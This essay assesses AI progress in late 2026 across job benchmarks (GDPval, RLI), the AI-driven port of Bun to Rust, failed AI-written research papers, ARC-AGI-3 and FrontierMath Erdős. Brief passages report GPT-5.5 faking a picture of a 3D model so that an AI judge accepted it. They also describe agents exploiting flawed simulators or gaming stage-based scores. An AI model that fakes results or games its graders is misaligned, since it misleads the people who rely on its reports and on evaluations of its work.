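| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, audio, graphic design |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Who judges | Experts, comparing AI's work with a professional's | Trained evaluators, comparing AI's work with the freelancer's |
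| Best score at launch, late 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Best score, mid-2026 | no comparable figure | 15.8% |

Claude Opus 4.1 earned the GDPval launch score, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored only 12.4%. The February figures come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which reports that experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called another 14% of comparisons a tie. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, more recently ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its own version of GDPval. That version compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far they have moved relative to professionals.

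GDPval is strong evidence that AI's gains extend beyond programming, because it covers many kinds of office work in occupations that OpenAI chose for their economic importance. Yet AI that matched or beat professionals on 74% of these tasks succeeded at only 4% of the freelance projects. Brand and Burnham explain the gap by the projects' greater length and AI's general weakness with images, video and sound. Length probably explains little of it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that AI was no less likely to succeed at RLI projects that had taken the freelancer longer. METR's forecasts depend on longer tasks being harder, so the growing length of programming tasks AI can complete is a poor guide to when it will be able to do this kind of work.

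The RLI score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. Some of the increase came from giving agents more resources. The first agents had an hour and at most $30 of computing per project, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts. Claude Fable 5, which holds the record, also had a $150 budget. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% with the same tools and a $50 budget that it rarely used up, so much of the improvement probably came from the model itself.

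Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, where the odds of success grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds on the RLI grew about sevenfold in those eight months. If that continued, AI would complete more than half of the projects to a professional standard in early 2027 and about 90% by late 2027. This extrapolation is crude, because it uses only two points, the set-up changed between them, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways the curve doesn't capture. Still, it shows that a score of 15.8% is only weak evidence against rapid progress.

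Even a perfect score on either benchmark would leave a lot of work untested. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client, physical labour, or results that take a long time to judge. Both benchmarks supply all the necessary information at the start, so the agent never has to ask what the client really wants. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. They also discuss APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks in which agents work with folders full of irrelevant files. These tasks take experts about two hours, but the best model completed just 30% of them in February. The designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI, so the irrelevant files may be only part of the reason for the low score.

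Workplace use of AI is consistent with these results but supports them less than it seems to. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers, recruiters and finance staff switched to its programming agent, Codex, as their main AI tool around April 2026. Outside the company, the number of individual users who aren't developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. These figures measure use, not the quality of the results. Staff in OpenAI's business departments were using Codex for programming more than a quarter of the time, so part of its spread to other professions comes from people in those professions having it write code.

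### A successful port and two rejected papers

Two projects from 2026 show how much AI's performance can vary between demanding tasks. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

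Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide to translating from Zig to Rust. He tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and two more copies reviewed each piece of code, looking only for reasons it was wrong. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of the code worked at that point, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling. The agents then worked through Bun's tests, which contain a million checks and run the same way whichever language Bun is written in.

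Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. He wrote that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had been running on the new version since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence of this in his own copy of the tool.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional funds for experiments to produce a publishable paper on each question.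 The original authors graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for logistics such as a bug in the harness. This was better than most of the collaborators who answered Kirgis and colleagues' question about likely failures had expected. Nine of those 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers were bad. The original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

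The clearest difference between the two projects is how easily the agents could check their work. When the new version of Bun failed a test, the agents working on it knew something was wrong and roughly where to look. The research agents had no test that could show whether they had answered the question.

The research agents had AI reviewers, as the Bun agents did, and those reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later condemned, such as hand-picked examples. In Bun, a typical objection was that some code would free the same piece of memory twice, and a one-line change fixed it. Fixing the design of an experiment, however, may mean throwing away several days' work. When reviewers objected to a design, the research agents kept it and added caveats. The reviews also listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important.

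This weakness is partly a lack of taste, meaning a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and when the evidence is good enough. Sumner provided most of the taste that the Bun project needed. He chose Rust, decided to translate everything at once, and told Claude to keep the existing structure even where a Rust programmer would have structured the code differently. The research agents had to make such decisions themselves.

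Hidden context also matters, though perhaps more in ordinary jobs than in these two projects. The old code recorded almost every decision about how Bun should behave, so the agents seldom had to guess what anybody wanted. The research agents also had most of the information they needed, including the question, the conference's review form and the internet. But ordinary jobs often depend on things nobody puts in the instructions, such as a supplier's discount that one manager agreed by email.

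The comparison between the projects is imperfect because Sumner supervised his agents for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when it went wrong, while the research agents worked almost alone. He also had a better model, since Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8 on the RLI. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them, so they can't say how often agents would fail at research in general. But when they repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different harness, they saw nearly all the same failures. Models also designed useless evaluations for METR's staff. The weakness in judgement is therefore unlikely to be limited to one model, but newer models with a researcher guiding them might do considerably better.

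### Superhuman engineers only?

Lambert, who researches language models, thinks AI's progress will remain uneven. He thinks top researchers at AI companies expect AI to surpass them at their own jobs within a few years because they are watching it get dramatically better at engineering. He agrees that models will soon be superhuman at running AI software across large numbers of chips, because so much of that work has a measurable target, such as lowering the cost of producing an answer. He even thinks that in two or three years AI could automate much of the research into how to pre-train today's kind of model. But he expects this to produce cheaper models and easier experiments, not a different kind of model. He also doubts that models will necessarily become superhuman in economically valuable ways outside mathematics and programming.

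The rejected papers fit this view, since the agents were excellent engineers and poor researchers. The best reply to Lambert is that AI may not need to generalise from programming. Developers can train it directly on law, purchasing, animation and everything else, even if each subject requires its own data. In its analysis of benchmark scores, Epoch AI treats this as a real possibility and sees no limit in principle to how many subjects developers could cover. Developers are already spending heavily on this training. Lambert says that a surprising number of companies selling practice environments for reinforcement learning have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He calls much of what they sell poor but clearly fixable, which is a reason to expect further gains as the quality improves.

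The reply works only if developers can also tell good work from bad. Brockman hopes AI judges will help with this, and the RLI provides a useful test. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that could open and inspect the finished files, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators'. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's AI is still bad at operating that kind of software. A model trained to get such a judge's approval might learn to fake better pictures.

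AI judges do better with office documents. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Where AI judges fail, developers can pay people to grade the work, although this is slower and more expensive. So the reply to Lambert is fairly convincing for work that an expert can judge from the finished product, which includes a lot of writing, analysis and design. It is much less convincing for work whose quality shows only after months, such as choosing a supplier or a research topic.

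Lambert's doubts are also mainly about superhuman ability, but the claim requires only ordinary competence. Even if he is right that AI will surpass the best people only in mathematics and engineering, it could still become good enough to do most office tasks.

### Jagged capabilities

AI's uneven abilities are easy to see in freelance work. Current models can take minutes to produce digital art or code that would take a person hours, but the Center for AI Safety found that they still couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which skilled people do quickly. Human abilities are uneven too, but in more familiar ways. An employer can safely assume that an accountant who can work through a complicated tax return can also count the chairs in a photograph.

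A new model can improve on some tasks and get worse on others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at automating business processes and reasoning about professional documents, but scored about 45 Elo points lower on the company's version of GDPval. That gap means the older model would win about 56% of comparisons between the two. GPT-6 Astra took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have done less work on each task rather than lost any ability.

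Uneven ability across tasks makes average scores misleading for anyone who wants to automate a whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 10% of the time at the last. Its average success rate is 90%, but if every step has to go right and failures are independent, it completes the job only 9% of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise the completion rate to 10%, whereas improving the weak step to 50% would raise it to 46%, even though the average would increase by only four points.

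*Agents' Last Exam* is a benchmark of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The average seems to include credit for partial success, so the pass rate matters more to a company that needs finished work.

An agent with one weak step can still be useful. If a person takes over the step it usually fails, the agent in the example will complete the other nine steps 91% of the time, and the person may get through many more jobs in a day. But the company still needs that person, and has to know which step to give them. The weak step is easy to spot if the agent visibly gets stuck, but harder if it produces a convincing picture of a bathroom it never properly modelled.

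Developers can also work on the steps that AI does badly once they know about them, as they did with arithmetic. Much of the disagreement about dates is over how long this takes, because a job can't be fully automated until AI has every skill the job needs. METR had data on very few fields where AI's time horizons were still short, and concluded that it didn't know whether horizons in such fields would catch up or stagnate.

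## How quickly can an AI system learn a task it was not trained on?

A missing skill matters much less if an AI system can learn it in an afternoon than if its developer needs a year to add it. By late 2026, the best models could work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. Jobs whose results take months to appear are far harder to learn, and extra computing power does little to speed up the learning.

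Having a skill is different from being able to learn new ones. A chess program that beats every human player after millions of practice games may still be unable to play draughts, while a child who plays chess badly can learn draughts in ten minutes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that researchers testing AI had mostly measured skill and treated it as intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the new tasks were, so a model that has practised on ten thousand tax returns shows very little intelligence by completing another.

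Developers can't train a model in advance on software that comes out next week or on the habits of one particular office, so a system that can do nearly any task must also be able to learn after training. For a task like preparing a tax return, the customer won't care whether the system learned the skill during training or afterwards.

### Five ways to learn a job

Suppose a shipping company wants an agent to fill in its customs declarations. The agent could learn the job in five main ways. The times and costs in the table are rough estimates for a model that already knows a fair amount about forms and trade.

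| Route | What the agent learns from | Time | Compute | How long the skill lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The company's manual and three finished declarations | Seconds to minutes | A little, each time it reads the material | Until the material leaves the model's input |
| Written notes | Its own rejected declarations | Days or weeks, as rejections come in | A little more reading each time | As long as the agent keeps the notes and can find them |
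| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of old declarations | Hours to days | A few chips | Permanently, in that version of the model |
| Reinforcement learning | Thousands of attempts in a simulated customs office | Weeks to months, including building the simulation | Sometimes thousands of chips | Permanently, in that version of the model |
| Retraining the shared model | Records from agents at many companies | Months, until the next release | Part of a large training run | Permanently, for every user of the new model |

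In-context learning is the quickest way for a model to learn a new task, but it works much better when the model reasons before answering. Chollet's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from a foundation Chollet co-founded, models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. The best reasoning models now solve 98.5% of them.

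An AI agent can make its learning last longer by keeping notes, without any change to the model. If customs rejects a declaration because the weight is in pounds, the agent can write down the reason and read it before filling in the next declaration. But it has to identify the reason correctly. If it blames a different box on the form, it will repeat its mistake every time it reads the note.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the new task, which makes it more likely to produce what the company's clerks wrote. The model will also reproduce the clerks' errors, and the training may damage skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sometimes a few examples are enough. Contestants in a 2024 ARC Prize competition fine-tuned a model on each puzzle's own examples before it answered, and scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A year later, the winning team used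 this method, along with artificially generated puzzles, to score 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a very small model.

Reinforcement learning can make an agent better than the clerks at writing customs declarations, because it rewards declarations that customs would accept, whether or not a clerk would have written them that way. But the simulation has to accept and reject the same declarations as the real customs office. If the simulated rules contain a mistake, the agent may learn to exploit it and then fail at the real office.

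The last route shares what one company's agent learned with every agent. The developer collects records of the agents' work, removes the bad or confidential ones, and trains the next model on the rest. Customers have to allow this, and the lessons have to be useful to other companies. A rule about customs codes would help thousands of companies, but one manager's preference for short product descriptions would help only her own company.

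### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is the most direct test of how quickly AI can learn something new. ARC Prize built it partly because it suspected models had been trained on puzzles resembling those in its earlier tests. Developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

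ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy, and later ones combine the rules in harder ways. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and depend only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. ARC Prize published 25 demonstration games and kept 110 harder ones private, with deliberately little overlap in their rules. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models.

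The score depends on how many actions the AI needs. If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI finishes it in *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize averages the levels within each game, giving more weight to later ones, and then averages the games. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

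ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it on their first try. It kept only the games that met this standard. Most people would not score 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

AI scores rose extremely quickly in 2026:

| Model | Result published, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
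|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and both figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses that differ in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write but discards its private reasoning after every action. With the Provider Adapter, the model keeps this reasoning between actions, and the software condenses the record when it becomes too long.

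OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before it released Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let the same model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a shared set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

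The 62.7% score is therefore the one to compare with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had published without mentioning the different harnesses. But 99.9% is the better guide to how well a customer's agent could learn these games, because customers can use the same memory features. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness, so remembering what had already happened apparently helped it more than thinking longer about each move.

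Several later models have also scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October 2026 and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list omits the harness used, but its score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7% score. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

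### How much do the games show?

Astra's result is impressive by Chollet's standard. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it eventually won. Astra recorded the rules, the positions of objects and its plans in a compact notation it invented for each game.

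Astra needed less experience than people, but it cost more. Running it through the private games at its best setting cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they solved. The difference may not last long, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

A more serious doubt is whether the models had already practised on similar tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a puzzle with common rules, but worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks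 this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although his test can't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 that way.

This is a good reason not to attribute all of Opus 5's gain to better general learning. It is weaker evidence about Astra, which scored far higher. A model also can't learn the rules of a private game by practising on similar ones, so Astra still had to discover them. As another example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel to a popular one, so much of it would have been familiar.

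The games are also small. Successful human testers took a median of about eight minutes. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a definite end. By contrast, a new purchasing manager might wait months to find out whether a supplier was a good choice, and even then might not know why. ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI.

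### Why trial and error is expensive for long tasks

Reinforcement learning gets little information from a task that ends only in success or failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The average information from a pass/fail attempt is highest, at one bit, when the success rate p is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure gives only about 0.015 bits because it was expected. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

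A pass-or-fail result carries no more information when the attempt takes longer. An agent that succeeds half the time at a ten-minute task gets six bits per hour of work. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time at a 40-hour task gets 0.002 bits per hour, about 3,000 times less. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but someone still has to pay for every attempt. The result also doesn't identify which of the agent's thousands of steps caused a failure.

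These figures apply only to the final result. During the task, the agent also sees error messages, documents and replies from people, which contain far more information than the final result does. It can learn from them in context or by taking notes. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes poor use of this information when it adjusts the weights using only the final score.

Scoring intermediate stages gives an agent much more information to learn from. Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent has a 63% chance of passing each one, so it completes the whole task about 1% of the time. If a verifier checks every stage and stops the attempt at the first failure, each attempt yields about 2.5 bits of information on average, roughly 30 times as much as a single pass-or-fail result at the end. The program that won ARC-AGI-3's preview competition, with a score of 12.6%, used a similar idea. Random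 actions very rarely led to a win, so the program learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and it could check those predictions after every move.

An agent scored on intermediate stages may learn to pass them without achieving the goal. A purchasing agent that gets credit for each quotation it collects may collect dozens of useless ones. Stage scores therefore work best when each stage is necessary and easy to check, such as getting a program to compile before it can run.

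Demonstrations provide even more information. In fine-tuning, the model predicts every token of an expert's work and learns from each one it predicted poorly. A demonstration of 1,000 tokens that carried an average of one bit per token would contain as much information as more than 12,000 pass-or-fail results at a 1% success rate. Much of that information would concern the expert's wording or habits, so the real advantage is smaller. Demonstrations can also make later practice more productive. If they raise the agent's success rate from 1% to 20%, each attempt provides about nine times as much information.

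A model that already understands contracts from earlier training starts with a much better chance of negotiating one than a model that has to discover what a contract is. Developers can also begin with tasks the agent completes about half the time and move on to longer ones as it improves. Learning a 40-hour task by trial takes a lot of compute at first, but it will take less as agents improve at four-hour tasks and start to succeed at more of the 40-hour ones. Starting with shorter tasks works less well when a task has no useful shorter version.

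### Learning on the job

Even a model that learns quickly from its input may not improve over months as an employee does. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued this in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had tried using models to edit transcripts and choose clips, and found that they did passable work but had no good way to get better at it. A human assistant, he argued, would learn his preferences and work out what had caused a mistake. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending a pupil away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next pupil, who has never played.

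Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. In 2026 developers made clear progress on the part that memory can provide. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games without changing the model's weights, which shows that the model had seemed unable to learn partly because the harness was erasing what it had worked out. But these games are all much shorter than an employee's first month on a job.

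Epoch AI estimates that a person's thoughts during an eight-hour working day amount to about 240,000 tokens, or about 60 million over a year of 250 working days. A model that can read a million tokens at once could keep about four days of this word for word. For the rest, it would have to rely on summaries or search its records. People forget most of what they think too, but what they practise changes how they work even when they can't recall the details. Notes preserve facts and procedures well, such as which box customs checks first, but they preserve judgement less well when it is hard to put into words.

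Updating the weights as an agent works would come closer to human learning. But the agent might learn from a bad example or forget something it used to know. The developer would also have to test thousands of slightly different models instead of one, and one customer's confidential information could end up in a model that another customer uses. Keeping each customer's changes separate would prevent that leak but also stop different customers' agents from learning from one another.

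The strongest reply to Patel is that AI doesn't need to learn as efficiently as one employee if it can combine the experience of many copies. Epoch AI argues that millions of AI workers could learn from their separate interactions and share the results, acquiring missing skills much faster than people. Ten thousand copies would together gain 40 working years of experience in a day. In a week, a developer could collect hundreds of examples of a rare customs declaration that a trainee clerk might see once a decade.

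Sharing notes is the fastest way for one model to pass on what it has learned to another. Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, reports that notes from GPT-5.6 raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 37% to 96% on ARC-AGI-3. The smaller model also wrote only a third as much text per game. This is a vendor's own result on public games, and a player with good notes no longer faces a completely unfamiliar game. Still, the result suggests that this transfer can happen within minutes, even between different models. Where notes aren't enough, the developer can retrain the shared model, which takes longer.

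Pooling what the copies learn works best when they have different experiences, can tell which attempts went well, and face problems that recur elsewhere. It helps with customs rules, medical coding and common software. It helps much less with knowledge specific to one office, because the other copies never encounter it. Pooling also doesn't make results arrive sooner. If 10,000 copies choose suppliers today and it takes six months to see how those choices turn out, their developer will have to wait six months for the evidence, though it will then have plenty.

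### A training environment for every occupation

Developers could avoid much of this problem by training models in advance on simulated versions of most jobs. An environment for purchasing might contain a copy of the accounting software, invented suppliers with their own prices and habits, AI models playing the manager and the sales staff, and tasks with scoring rules. The agent would practise thousands of times before it worked for a real company. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on data that models generate through such interactions could also help if high-quality human data runs out.

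According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model already knows enough about it and receives exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. The paper predicts that companies will pay for this first in fields where they can assemble the data and expect a profit. It describes this dependence on prepared knowledge as a fundamental weakness compared with people, but a company that sells AI for purchasing may not mind as long as its customers' purchases go well.

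The cost seems manageable for work that software can score. Suppose an occupation needs 10,000 practice tasks, and an expert paid $100 an hour takes three hours to write and check each one. The tasks would cost $3 million. The US government's occupational classification lists 867 detailed occupations, so covering all of them would cost about $2.6 billion, not including software and compute. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, large AI companies could probably afford it over several years.

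If training takes 100,000 attempts and an expert spends half an hour judging each one, grading adds $5 million to the cost per occupation. That would still be worthwhile for an occupation with many thousands of workers, but not for a procedure that five people follow at one company, since their combined wages might be $400,000 a year. An agent has to learn tasks like that from instructions, notes and a few examples, or the company will keep using people.

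Money helps less when results arrive slowly. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and the developer needs the results of one round to improve the model for the next. If an agent is learning to choose suppliers and each result takes six months, 20 rounds take ten years. Running more copies of the agent makes each round larger but doesn't shorten it. Developers can instead train a model on old records to predict how a supplier will perform, but those records cover only the suppliers that people chose, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have performed. The agent might also learn to choose suppliers that the predictor rates highly for the wrong reasons.

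The case for occupational training is stronger if practice in many fields also makes a model better at learning a new one. ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence on both sides. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 while working on three of the public games. This preparation raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game they hadn't seen, but the score on another stayed at 0%. By September, Astra could score nearly 100% across the private games without a harness built for them. Nobody has run a comparable test in which agents start an unfamiliar job and work at it for several months.

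## Can more compute make up for what a model cannot yet do?

If compute is one of the main limits on AI, a system that fails at a task should often succeed when given more compute. This does happen when the model occasionally gets the task right and there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. More compute helps very little when the model makes the same mistake every time, or when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

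### Longer reasoning, search and teams

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, so it can check its work and try a second method. How much this helps depends on the question. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits, all written by the circuit designer Behzad Razavi. Reasoning helped most when a model had to work out how a drawn circuit operates. It helped less on questions about how a change would affect performance, which a model can partly answer by remembering textbooks.

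Longer reasoning doesn't always correct a bad first impression. Models usually named a familiar circuit first and analysed the drawing afterwards. One drawing resembles a cascode, a standard arrangement of two transistors, but has a different type of transistor at the bottom. Claude Opus 4.8 found the symbols unclear but still called the circuit a textbook cascode. On another lookalike, most of the failed answers identified the transistors correctly but still named the familiar circuit it resembled.

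The last few points on this test were also the most expensive. Getting three answers to every question cost less than $3 with a model that scored about 88% and about $8 with one that scored about 95%. The top score of 98.3% cost another $20. Some models cost more than twice as much as the top-scoring one without beating it. Since these are different models, the figures don't show how much a bigger budget would improve any one model's score.

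Search can take much less compute than starting again after every failure. Suppose again that a model has a 63% chance of getting each stage of a ten-stage task right. It needs about 100 full attempts on average to complete the task, or 1,000 stages of work. If it can check each stage and repeat only the ones that went wrong, it needs about 16 stages. This saving is possible only if the model can check each stage before going on to the next.

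Several agents can also divide up a task or review one another's work, as the copies of Claude did when they translated Bun. Agents can translate different files at the same time, but in research one result often determines what to try next. Phil Trammell argues, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) mentions an earlier test on open mathematical conjectures in which agents that could delegate to other agents did no better than a basic agent.

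Money also helps only if the agent uses it. One of the research agents whose papers were rejected stopped exploring long before it had planned to.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. More attempts don't help if the chance is zero, and in practice they help little if it is very small. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $5 million on average.

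The formula covers only whether there is a good answer among the attempts. With p = 2%, a user who runs 100 attempts gets about two good answers and 98 bad ones, and picking one at random still gives a 2% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. Otherwise the user needs a verifier.

Even a fairly accurate verifier may accept more incorrect answers than correct ones. Suppose about 2% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the incorrect ones. Only 29% of the answers it accepts are then correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the proportion that are correct stays the same. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects had this problem. It accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so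 at most about a third of the work it accepted was good.

The attempts also have to be independent, and they usually aren't. A model that averages a 2% success rate across 100 tasks might have a 2% chance on every attempt at each task, in which case 100 attempts per task would solve about 87 of the tasks. But it might instead always succeed at two tasks and never at the others, in which case 100 attempts per task would solve only those two.

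Actual results fall between these extremes. In 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, the two runs would have shared less than one solved problem on average, and the second run would have added about five new ones. They shared four, so the second run added two.

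Attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same questions because every copy has the same knowledge and habits. On one Razavi-Bench question, Claude Fable 5 mistook the same component for a more familiar one in all three trials. A user could try different models instead, but they may have learned the same habit from the same textbooks.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is about the best case for repeated attempts, because a computer can check a proof. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a catalogue of them. Bloom chose 68 problems still open in August 2026 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program that is extremely hard to fool then checks the result.

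Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. The table covers every problem that Astra attempted more than once.

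| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

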